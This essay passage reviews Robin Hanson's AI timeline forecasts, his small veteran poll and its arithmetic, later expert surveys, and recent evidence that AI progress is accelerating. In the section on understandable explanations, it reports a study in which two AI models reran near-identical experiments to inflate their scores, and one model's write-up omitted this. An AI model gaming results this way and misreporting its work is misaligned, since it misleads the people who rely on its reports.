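Since 2008, AI built from scratch has gone from chess programs and hand-typed facts to language models that hold conversations, write working software and solve research-level mathematics problems. Moll and Imas called this progress an explosion in 2026, and Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated it. AI companies also earn money from imperfect systems, an advantage that emulation lacks.

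Much of the difference in progress between the two routes comes from data. Schons notes that leading AI models in late 2025 had about a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what a model does. A mouse brain model with 10,000 parameters per neuron would have nearly as many. AI developers can set their models' parameters by training on enormous amounts of existing text, while neuroscientists have to collect their data through surgery, microscopy and proofreading. Hanson thought AI builders could add human knowledge only slowly, but it turned out to be much easier to take from writing than from brains.

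Scott Alexander concluded in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that Hanson's emulation-first scenario was "looking less likely" because machine learning had progressed much faster than uploading. The case for this is much stronger in late 2026, but the order is not settled, because Hanson's forecast is about which route reaches human level first and neither has clearly done so.

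His forecast for emulation itself still looks reasonable. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated how computing, scanning, funding and neuroscience might develop, and found a significant chance of emulation before 2064 if it is possible at all. Schons's optimistic estimate for the first human emulation is the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but he says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. He also expects it to combine data from many brains, so it would not have any particular person's memories. Hanson's ems, which are copies of particular people, would be a further step that Schons considers more speculative.

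If nobody can build a brain emulation before 2045, emulation will come first only if AI built from scratch is still below human level in 2045 and emulation then arrives before AI reaches that level. Someone who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI will still be below human level in 2045, and gives emulation even odds after that, should put the chance of emulation coming first at 15 percent. To think emulation more likely than not to come first, as Hanson did in the early 2020s, they would have to believe that AI built from scratch will probably still be below human level in 2045. Hanson does believe this, since his median date for human-level AI is about 2150, so his forecast that emulation will come first depends on his forecast of slow AI.

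### Could emulation still catch up?

Today's AI is not yet human-level if the standard is nearly all mental work, though this is harder to maintain by Hanson's looser 2008 standard of "most important mental tasks". Even if AI falls short of both standards, that means only that emulation could still come first. For that to happen, AI built from scratch would have to stall for decades just after a period of very fast progress, while neuroscientists solved problems that they have not yet solved for a worm.

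AI tools might also speed up emulation. They already do much of the tracing in connectomics, and proofreading was the largest cost in the Wellcome Trust's estimate. Schons expects AI to bring extraordinary gains at some stages but doubts that it will speed up the whole process as much, because researchers have to handle living and dead tissue, and chemistry and physics limit how fast they can work. Emulation would also have to overtake AI research that uses the same tools. An AI able to solve the remaining problems of neuroscience on its own would probably already be close to human level, in which case AI built from scratch would have come first.

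Perhaps the best reply a defender could make is that more money could also help. Schons thinks about $100 million might pay for a good emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a young fish, in three to eight years. The field has a few hundred people, and it could grow very quickly if a large AI company or a government supported it. But these are possibilities that depend on funding, and Hanson was forecasting what would happen.

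Language models could be seen as a loose kind of brain copy, because they learn from what human brains have produced. Schons told the Allen Institute, which took part in the 2025 report, that "in a sense, large language models are brain simulators", but in his 2026 essay he writes that they are not, because they process information differently from a brain. The 2025 report distinguishes more clearly between a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, and an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes.

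Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary does not mention, it will probably produce a false one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. Language models are therefore not ems, but they support Hanson's view that a capable machine has to inherit a great deal of human knowledge. But they acquired much of that knowledge within a few years, which he had not expected.

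## How did a poll of AI researchers come to imply centuries of waiting?

Hanson's expectation that AI built from scratch will take centuries comes largely from about fifteen short conversations with researchers between 2012 and 2017. He asked them how much of the distance to human ability their fields had covered in 20 years, and most said 10 percent or less. At 10 percent every 20 years, covering the whole distance would take 200 years.

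### How Hanson ran the poll

In August 2012 Hanson presented a paper at UAI, a conference for researchers who use probability in AI. When he gave a similar paper at the main international AI conference in 1991, an audience member asked how it could be AI "since it uses math". By 2012 nobody in the field would have asked that. The demonstration that most impressed him at UAI was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated 26.7 percent of its sentences true, and 7.9 percent as describing something important in the video. He thought this was good work on a very hard problem, with a long way to go.

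In a blog post a week later, Hanson asked how far AI had come in the last 20 years compared with how far it still had to go "to reach human level abilities". His own answer, for the probability-related work he knew best, was 5 to 10 percent, with no noticeable acceleration. Over 30 years he saw a slowdown, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probability in AI had been such a big advance. A few other UAI veterans roughly agreed. He then put the question to researchers he met at conferences, workshops and private events, and added their answers to the post until September 2017.

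Each answer is a fractional-progress estimate, or the share of the distance to human ability that a field has covered in a given period. That distance is measured from where the field stood at the start of the period.

Hanson wanted people who had spent at least 20 years in their field and could compare its present state with what they remembered. He also wanted them to judge the field as researchers had conceived it 20 years earlier. He explained that one can always look back and define areas that have made great progress. Someone who picks a field from today's list may well pick one that exists only because a method worked there, which makes progress in AI as a whole look faster than it was.

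### What the researchers answered

Hanson converted each share into a waiting time by linear extrapolation, assuming that the field would cover the remaining distance at the same average speed. If a field covered a share f in 20 years, the whole distance would take 20/f years, leaving 20(1−f)/f years to go. A share of 20 percent leaves 80 years, 10 percent leaves 180, and 5 percent leaves 380.

The table combines Hanson's notes with the list in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), which its editors updated as he added answers. The last column applies the formula starting from the year of each answer.

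| Year | Person | Field | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A few UAI attendees | Probability-related AI | 5–10% | None | 180–380 |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | No answer | Over 1,980 |
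| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | No answer | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level 20 years earlier | No answer | 0 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early vision in humans | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | No answer | 380 |
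| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | At human level 20 years earlier, now beyond it | No answer | 0 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years | 180 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | No answer | Over 3,980 |

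Peter Norvig of Google also replied, in 2014, but gave no percentage. He said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in 20 years. He added that computers had far surpassed people at finding every page relevant to a search but still had a long way to go at answering deeper questions.

Experts in nearly the same field could disagree sharply. Faltings and Kautz thought that constraint satisfaction, which means finding a solution that meets a set of conditions (a workable school timetable, for example), had reached human level by the 1990s. Rossi, who worked on constraint reasoning, put her field's progress at 10 percent and thought it was slowing. Cardie's and Kautz's estimates for language were only ten percentage points apart, but they imply waits that differ by a century.

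One problem is that "human level" has no fixed meaning in many of these fields. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) notes that Hanson's wording probably also varied, since he asked informally over several years. Meese studies how people see, so his 5 percent could describe how well scientists understand human vision rather than progress in AI.

The answers about pace vary by year, which the percentages don't show. The three that reported steady progress all date from 2012, while the four that reported acceleration all date from 2014 or later. Kelley, Kautz and Legault each said progress had accelerated in the few years before they answered, which means the acceleration began somewhere between 2011 and 2013.

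### From 5 percent to the year 2392

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) gives the most widely quoted figure from the poll, a median wait of 372 years from 2020. It takes the time needed for the whole distance and subtracts the 20 years already past and the years between the answer and 2020. Mitchell's answer of 5 percent, given in 2012, yields 400 − 20 − 8 = 372 years, or the year 2392. Hers is the median of the fifteen answers if fields already past human level count as a wait of zero.

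This median is sensitive to small differences in the answers because small shares imply very long waits. Nine of the fifteen answers were 5 percent, 10 percent or the range between them, and raising an answer from 5 to 10 percent shortens the implied wait by two centuries. Probably no one can tell whether a field has covered 5 or 10 percent of the way to a goal nobody has reached. Two more answers of 10 percent would have cut the median from 372 years to about 240, if the UAI attendees are counted as 7.5 percent.

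Hanson wrote in *The Age of Em* that at the past pace, half of AI's subfields would reach human level in about two to four centuries (20 years divided by 10 percent and by 5 percent). He expected broadly capable AI to take even longer, because it would probably need human-level ability in most subfields. He gave IEEE Spectrum the same range in 2017. He later gave a median of roughly 2150, which is earlier than the poll alone would suggest, but that estimate covers human-level AI of any kind, including emulations.

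The estimated wait depends greatly on how many subfields AI must master. AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. But Hall, Dollar and Husfeldt all put their fields below 1 percent, so if AI had to master even one of those three subjects first, the same arithmetic would give a wait of about 2,000 years or more. AI Impacts also mentions that people may call a system human-level once it excels in only a few subfields, which would shorten the wait.

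Peter McCluskey, in *AGI Timelines* (2016), a blog post on the assumptions of *The Age of Em*, pointed out that "subfield" can mean a task that AI has to master, such as vision or language. In that case the median is informative, and the slowest tasks may matter even more. "Subfield" can also mean a strategy for building AI, such as genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating natural selection. One successful strategy can make the others obsolete, and then their rate of progress hardly matters. McCluskey thought Hanson's list mixed the two meanings.

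He also saw a drawback in judging fields as researchers had conceived them 20 years earlier. The rule excludes recent fads, but also what researchers have since learned about which approaches work. McCluskey expected many older subfields to be dead ends. Knowledge representation could be an example, since large language models learned from ordinary writing instead.

### A larger survey gave shorter waits

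In May and June 2016, a team that included AI Impacts researchers put a version of Hanson's question to a much larger group. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team invited all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21 percent) responded. Each respondent received a random selection of the questions.

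AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the question's wording and credits the approach to Hanson. Respondents named the research area they had worked in longest. They then compared where the area was when they started with where it would need to be for software to have roughly human-level abilities at its tasks, and estimated what fraction of that distance the area had covered so far. The estimate therefore applied to each person's own time in the area, which could be two years or thirty. Respondents also said whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of that time. AI Impacts used the same wording in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

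For 2016, AI Impacts received 111 answers that looked usable and excluded those that put a field at or beyond human level, leaving 107. The results depend strongly on the respondents' experience.

| Group | People | Median wait from 2020 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 years | 2044 |
| Everyone | 107 | 36 years | 2056 |
| 10 or more years | 38 | 86 years | 2106 |
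| 20 or more years | 8 | 142 years | 2162 |
| Hanson's poll | About 15 | 372 years | 2392 |

The same method gives estimates from 24 to 372 years, depending on who answers. Experience seems to explain part of the gap between the two polls, since the 2016 veterans come closer to Hanson's group than their younger colleagues do. But there were only eight of them, and their median is still less than half that of Hanson's group. The choice of fields may explain some of the rest. The 2016 survey covered only machine learning researchers, so it missed analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, both on Hanson's list.

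In 2016, people who named machine learning as a whole gave answers that imply a median wait of 32 years, while the answers of people who named a narrower subfield imply 44. The wait for the whole field ought to be longer, since its subfields should have reached human level by the time it does.

### Why Hanson trusted the veterans

When AI Impacts showed Hanson the comparison in February 2020, he replied that he had limited his sample to people with at least 20 years in a field, and asked for the same filter on the 2016 data. He had explained this preference in the 2019 interview with AI Impacts. Someone new to AI sees a program win at Go and thinks human-level AI is close, he said, much as people in the 1960s expected a machine that could play chess to be able to do anything, whereas he thought a veteran could list the simplifications that made Go easier than most real problems.

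Hanson also had a reason to ask about the past instead of asking for a date. He cited construal-level theory from psychology, which holds that when people consider something abstract and far away, they trust simple theories and neglect messy details. Most people expect to have a happy marriage someday, he said, but are less sure how next week will go with the person they are seeing. A researcher who has worked on the same problems for 20 years knows which are still unsolved, and Hanson thought that knowledge was a better basis for a forecast.

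The 2016 survey supports his distrust of direct forecasts. Respondents who were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a median of 40 years for an even chance. Others who were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation gave 90 years. A machine that beats people at every task can also do every job, so the second date shouldn't be later than the first. But asking about past progress does not always produce a longer forecast. The direct answer of 40 years from 2016 gives 2056, the same year AI Impacts got from all 107 fractional-progress estimates.

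Grace and colleagues found that researchers' seniority, measured from the start of their doctorates, did not predict when they expected AI to arrive when the survey asked them for a date. Hanson's conclusion depends on trusting veterans' reports of past progress over their forecasts. This choice is defensible because they saw that progress themselves. But as AI Impacts noted in its review of the surveys, turning two decades of experience into a single fraction is difficult and may introduce errors.

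### The rival reading: recent progress was faster

Veterans' answers could also imply longer waits because their careers include slow early years. In the 2016 survey, 67 percent said their field had moved faster in the second half of their time in it, and 10 percent said the first half. The median respondent had worked in their field for only six years, so most were comparing very recent periods.

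Suppose a field covers 2 percent of the distance to human ability in one decade and 8 percent in the next. A researcher who worked in the field for both decades correctly reports 10 percent in 20 years, which implies 180 more years. A colleague who arrived for the second decade correctly reports about 8 percent in ten years, which implies about 112 more. The newcomer's figure better reflects the current pace. But if the pace keeps quadrupling every decade, the field will reach human ability in less than 15 years, and both extrapolations are far too long.

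AI Impacts considered both readings and did not choose between them. Even the newcomers' answers imply too long a wait if the acceleration continues, but the veterans' long-term average may be the better guide if the acceleration is temporary.

A third possibility is that the experience effect is mostly a product of the arithmetic. If a researcher with six years in the field answers 13 percent, the implied wait is 40 years from 2016, which matches the median for everyone. If one with 20 years answers 12 percent, the implied wait is about 147 years, close to the veterans' median. Newcomers and veterans may have given much the same percentages for very different lengths of time. They would do so if recent progress had been rapid, but also if they habitually named some modest number whatever the period.

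### How much can fifteen answers show?

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, listed Hanson's respondents among groups not selected by objective criteria, describing them as "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress". The blogger Scott Alexander complained in 2016 that Hanson had passed over more rigorous surveys for an informal one that suited his views. McCluskey partly agreed with both sides, because he thought careful sampling guards against wishful thinking and the outside view corrects a large and well-documented error. He followed the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's advice to balance inside and outside views, and was glad to have both kinds of survey.

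The answers were also not fully independent. Hanson published his own estimate of 5 to 10 percent before he asked most of the others, and Norvig mentioned in his reply what Cardie and Faltings had said. Anyone who knew the earlier figures could have adjusted their answer toward them, though Husfeldt, at 0.5 percent, and Cardie, at 20 percent, did not.

The poll's timing is a more serious weakness than its small size, and polling more veterans in the same years would not have fixed it. Hanson collected six of the fifteen answers in 2012 and 2013, before deep learning had spread through most of AI. Even the later answers mostly describe the years before that spread, because each covers a 20-year period. Legault's 5 percent covers 1996 to 2016, and he saw acceleration only in the last quarter of that period.

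Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that past experience is a guide only while AI stays in "a similar regime", with similar problems, tools, people and incentives. Four of the researchers he polled had already told him that progress was speeding up.

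## How well has the centuries-long timeline survived?

The centuries-long timeline has held up badly in most of the fields Hanson asked about. Language technology has improved far faster than the researchers' answers implied, but robots still handle objects much worse than people do. Human-level AI could still be a century away, but only if progress slows sharply and stays slow.

### The polled fields in 2025 and 2026

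Hanson's poll implies how far each field should have come by now, as well as an arrival date. A field that covered 5 percent of the distance in the 20 years to 2012 would, at the same speed, reach 8.5 percent by 2026. Nobody can measure how far each field has actually come, so the last column of the table is a judgment.

| Field | Share covered in 20 years | Share by 2026 at the same pace | How the old pace looks now |
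|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20% (2013); 10% (2016) | 33%; 15% | Far too slow |
| Analogical reasoning | 5% (2012) | 8.5% | Far too slow |
| Robotic grasping | Under 1% (2014) | Under 1.6% | Too slow, but closest to events |
| Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% (2017) | Under 0.75% | Far too slow for clear explanations, uncertain for true ones |

In 2014 Peter Norvig told Hanson that computers still had a long way to go at answering deeper questions. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander later checked AI's record against 32 milestones whose dates researchers had predicted in the 2016 survey. He judged that AI had learned by 2022 to answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert and by 2023 to write a high school history essay, but could not yet translate as well as a fluent amateur. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego,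 ran a Turing test in which each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine, then decided which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a humanlike character, judges took it for the person 73 percent of the time. That result is hard to reconcile with the field having covered only 15 percent, or even 33 percent, of the distance to human ability.

Language models are weaker at doing a whole job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

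Melanie Mitchell gave her answer of 5 percent for analogical reasoning in 2012. In 2023, psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, found that GPT-3 matched or beat college students on most of their text-based analogy problems. In October 2025, Mitchell and her colleagues tested newer models on grid puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few examples and applying it to a new case. Some models matched people's accuracy when the puzzles were presented as text. But the rules the models said they had used were often shortcuts based on surface features, and their accuracy fell sharply when the puzzles were presented as pictures. A large gap remains in the kind of reasoning Mitchell studies, but 8.5 percent is still far too low, because programs now equal people on some tests of it.

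Hanson's own example from 2012 was the program that described short videos. Raters judged 26.7 percent of its sentences true. A reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out that mixing in human sentences, without telling the raters which were which, would have been more informative because it would have shown what score a person gets. In 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 85 percent on Video-MME, a set of four-option questions about videos up to an hour long. The two figures are not directly comparable, because picking a correct answer is easier than writing a true sentence and a guesser would get 25 percent, but the 2012 program could not have attempted the later test.

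Progress in robotic grasping has come closest to the old pace. One of Hanson's readers thought Aaron Dollar's "under 1 percent" implausibly low even at the time. In May 2025 Amazon presented Vulcan, a warehouse robot with a sense of touch. Amazon said it could pick and stow about 75 percent of the kinds of items it stocks at roughly the speed of its workers. Vulcan requests human help with the rest. But putting goods on shelves is a small part of what human hands do, and other manual skills have come later than researchers expected. In 2016 they thought a robot would fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021. Alexander judged that no robot could do so in 2023, and that none could assemble whatever Lego set it was given.

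Thore Husfeldt's field, explanations that people can understand, had the lowest share in the poll. Researchers in 2016 expected AI to be able to explain its moves in a computer game by 2026, and Alexander dates this ability to 2022. Today's models will explain almost anything in plain words, but their explanations of their own work can mislead. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, had two models carry out and write up a research project. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that chance would improve their scores. One model's report mentioned this only in passing, and the other's left it out. AI has nearly reached the goal if Husfeldt meant clear explanations, but it still has far to go if he meant accurate accounts of how a machine reached its result.

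### Why a straight line failed

The poll treated each field as advancing separately, at its own speed. In practice, developers found a method that works in many fields. They train a very large neural network on text, images and video, and the same network then answers questions, solves analogies, describes clips and explains its answers. Improving the network therefore advances all of these fields together. Robotic grasping has gained less, because the internet has few records of what fingers feel when they pick something up.

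Linear extrapolation also goes wrong whenever speed grows over time. Suppose a field's speed doubles every *d* years, and has been doing so since the start of the 20 years a researcher describes. After *t* years the field has covered

P(t) = k × (2^(t/d) − 1) percent,

where the constant *k* makes P equal the researcher's answer at 20 years. For an answer of 5 percent and a doubling time of five years, *k* is 1/3. P then reaches 100 after about 41 years, which is 21 years after the researcher answered. With a doubling time of ten years, *k* is 5/3 and the rest takes 39 years. The table starts from an answer given in 2012.

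| Speed | Covered by 2012 | Covered by 2026 | Years left in 2012 | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5% | 8.5% | 380 | 2392 |
| Doubles every ten years | 5% | 16% | 39 | 2051 |
| Doubles every five years | 5% | 37% | 21 | 2033 |

All three rows are consistent with what the researcher saw in 2012, so even an accurate answer of 5 percent doesn't show which one is right. Hanson asked about changes of pace because he needed to know whether the field was speeding up. In 2012 his respondents reported no change, so the first row was a fair reading of the evidence. Four of the later answers reported acceleration, which was a reason to favor a lower row.

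Acceleration also makes the percentage much less important. At constant speed, an answer of 10 percent instead of 5 cuts the remaining wait by 200 years. If speed doubles every five years, the same change cuts the wait by five years, from 21 to 16. At that rate of acceleration, Husfeldt's 0.5 percent would leave about 38 years instead of nearly 4,000. The date the acceleration began matters less. If a field had moved at constant speed until 2012 and then started doubling its speed every five years, the remaining 95 percent would take 29 years.

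When progress in a field accelerates, the field looks unfinished until very late. In the bottom row of the table, it covers half the distance in its last five years. AI's weak spots in 2026, such as laundry and office work, are therefore compatible with a finish either in the 2030s or centuries away.

### The growth of computing

Critics of the poll have used the growth of computing to argue that its result is absurd. The computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold in the 20 years before 2012. Business as usual for 372 years, the poll's median wait, would mean more than 18 further thousandfold increases, or growth by a factor of about 10^56.

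A more careful version separates economic growth from the falling price of computing. If the world economy keeps growing at 3.5 percent a year, it will be about 10^5 times larger after 372 years. If the price of computing keeps falling tenfold every 7.7 years, each dollar will buy 10^48 times as much. Multiplying these by the 10^23 calculations used to train GPT-3 gives a training run of 10^76 calculations. That is vastly more computing than evolution needed to produce human brains, and more than physics allows with all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth. Since evolution produced human intelligence with far less computing, the critics conclude that researchers would also need far less, and that something is wrong with the extrapolation.

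They think the mistake lies in how people judge percentages. A dollar that earns 10 percent a year takes 241 years to become ten billion dollars. After 217 years it has become one billion, a tenth of the target. An owner who extrapolates in a straight line would expect to wait nearly 2,000 more years, but the remaining 90 percent takes only 24. AI progress may work the same way, with most visible gains coming from the last few multiplications of computing power. Chimpanzee brains offer a hint of this. They are more than a tenth the size of human brains, but few researchers would say that an AI as capable as a chimpanzee had covered 90 percent of the distance to human ability.

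The argument has a gap, because more computing helps only if researchers know how to use it. Someone who thinks knowledge is the bottleneck can accept the figure of 10^76 and reply that most of the computing would be wasted. But that reply fits poorly with Hanson's other views. He has suggested that algorithms improve largely because faster hardware lets researchers try ideas that previously needed too much computing, and he has measured the distance to human-level AI in doublings of the economy as well as in years.

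A commenter on Overcoming Bias offered a better defense of the straight line in reply to the original post. Typical AI problems become exponentially harder to compute as they get larger, so exponentially growing hardware should produce linear progress. This may describe the two decades before 2012. But the argument ties progress to hardware growth, which then sped up. For several years in the 2010s, the computing used in the largest training runs rose about tenfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes three years instead of 20. If each thousandfold increase still covered only 5 percent of the distance, the remaining 95 percent would take 57 years.

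Even the view that best justifies Hanson's straight line would have shortened his forecast from centuries to decades while computing grew tenfold a year. That growth cannot last, because companies would soon run out of money to pay for it. When it slows, the wait lengthens again, which is probably the best remaining reason to think human-level AI might take until late this century.

### What later surveys found

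The surveys after the 2016 one asked researchers directly for dates, and their answers barely changed for six years and then became much earlier. The table gives the dates by which they saw a 50% chance of each outcome in the two 2016 questions, machines doing every task and machines doing every occupation. The figures combine everyone's probability estimates, so they differ from the median of individual answers.

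| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | About 740 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Researchers answered AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) in October 2023. Their forecast date for automating all occupations was 48 years earlier than the one researchers gave in the summer of 2022, though still in the next century. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

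Hanson's median of roughly 2150 is only 34 years later than the date forecast in 2023 for automating every occupation, so by that measure he looks mildly pessimistic. But the forecast for automating every task is closer to his own standard, which was if anything easier to meet because it excluded physical work. His median is about a century later than his peers' date for that.

Researchers' dates deserve only modest trust, however. Alexander found that the 2016 respondents had done well on milestones up to early 2023, with six coming earlier than their median and six later. The 2022 respondents did badly. They expected AI to win at top-level poker in 2027, although a program had already beaten champions in 2019. They also expected five other milestones to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT met them within three months. Over the six years between the two surveys, the typical milestone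 moved three years further into the future. Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, regardless of when they are asked. If so, the stability of the dates from 2016 to 2022 is weak evidence of how fast AI was progressing.

One forecast in the newest survey in the series, from December 2024, was off by even more. According to Todd, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years before that median. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

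People who already expected fast progress did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a group of mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected AI to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. One year of accurate forecasts is weak evidence for their 2030 date, but it means at least some people with short timelines understood the current pace.

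### Is AI progress speeding up?

A single doubling of the pace would not settle whether Hanson's forecast was right. A field that covers 5 percent of the way to human-level ability in 20 years and then moves twice as fast still needs another 190 years. His timeline is far too long only if progress keeps accelerating or is already many times faster, so the recent evidence on pace matters.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether AI progress has sped up by fitting eight kinds of curve to data on four measures of ability and checking how well each curve predicts later results. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures. The best fit for those three was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models starts higher and climbs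 two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, where models get five attempts to write working code without any tools, a single straight line fitted best.

The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming. In both, a computer can check whether an answer is right, which makes it easy to train models by rewarding correct ones. Progress may have been slower in fields without such checks, which include several in Hanson's poll.

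One of the three is the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, an organization that tests AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the horizon doubled every seven months on the original trend but about every three and a half months among models from 2024 and 2025. The faster rate amounts to about tenfold growth in a year, compared with 3.3-fold on the original trend.

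The most direct evidence comes from inside one company. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster the company now improves its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main figures:

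- On well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.
- Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other ways of analyzing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9.
- With models from all developers included, the speed-up is 1.4 times.
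- Perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration comes from AI helping with the research. Faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

The earlier period already included the first reasoning models, so this speed-up comes on top of part of the one Epoch AI found. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment about the causes. The 80 percent matters most for Hanson's timeline because AI that speeds up AI research could keep raising the pace, as in the lower rows of the acceleration table, while a one-time gain from another source would not.

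Owen and Bye's test shows how much of that research AI still can't do alone. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of improving an already trained language model. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with a method neither model had seen, which human researchers had recently published and in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

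On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But its approach made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 percent after Owen and Bye adjusted for that. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 produced no useful improvement. Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper describing the human method did better but still did not match that method, so the models had trouble carrying out research ideas as well as coming up with them.

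This result gives some support to Hanson's view that new insights are hard to come by. It is compatible with METR's finding, because AI can speed up research by writing code and running experiments while people still choose the ideas. METR also found that AI was not yet making highly significant contributions to model training on its own. How long the support for Hanson lasts depends on the next few generations of models, and Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast".

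Forecasters disagree about how quickly AI will progress from here. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists possible bottlenecks, including limited computing power and the need to collect data from real-world experiments. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, AI will probably be able to replace a company's entire research staff in 2027. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

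If they are right, Hanson's minimum of thirty years will prove too long by more than two decades. But several of their methods extend a recent trend, as Hanson did in 2012, and their own model had put the chance of this much acceleration by November 2026 at less than 4 percent. Their forecast moved this far because of one report, so another could move it back. The evidence that progress has sped up is much stronger than the evidence for any particular arrival date.

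### Three defenses of the forecast

Hanson's 2012 estimate is defensible because it assumed progress "at current rates," and those rates changed. That defense is weaker for his later forecast. By 2017, three of his respondents had reported that progress had sped up within the last few years, yet he still told IEEE Spectrum that human-level AI without emulation would take two to four centuries.

Another defense is that the more researchers learn about a task, the more work they find left to do. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* gives the example of self-driving cars. Sixteen years after a promising competition in 2007, they had driven millions of miles but still weren't ready for general use, because each solved problem exposed new ones, such as fire hoses, wet concrete and pranksters with traffic cones. AI that passes exams might likewise show researchers how much of human thinking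 exams leave out. On this view, the poll's respondents were too optimistic. If the true distance was twice what they thought, those who said their field had come 10 percent of the way should have said 5 percent.

The effect is real, and Epoch AI's office tasks are a good example of difficulties that exam scores had hidden. But goals that recede can still be reached. By April 2025, the self-driving car company Waymo was selling more than 250,000 rides a week. Second Thoughts also argued that language models were succeeding only at short tasks that need no extended creative work, but models now solve important open problems in mathematics. The fairest check uses goals that researchers wrote down in advance, since those cannot recede. On the milestones set in 2016, AI roughly kept to the experts' schedule until early 2023, and it ran well ahead of the schedule they gave in 2022. Both results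 seem to count against a centuries-long timeline.

Slow progress in physical skills supports Hanson more clearly. He expected human-level AI to depend on most subfields, and robotics appears twice in his poll. If machines must also match human manual skills, his timeline is still too long, but by less than it is for language. This slow progress doesn't support his later median estimate of 2150, because that estimate was for a standard that covered only intellectual work.

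## What became of his bets and of his prediction that the boom would bust?

Hanson has won at least one of his bets about AI and, judging by OpenAI's revenue, lost another. His bet on machine common sense passed its deadline in July 2026, apparently without a ruling. The AI boom, which in 2016 he thought "must soon bust", has since grown many times larger.

### The bet on common sense

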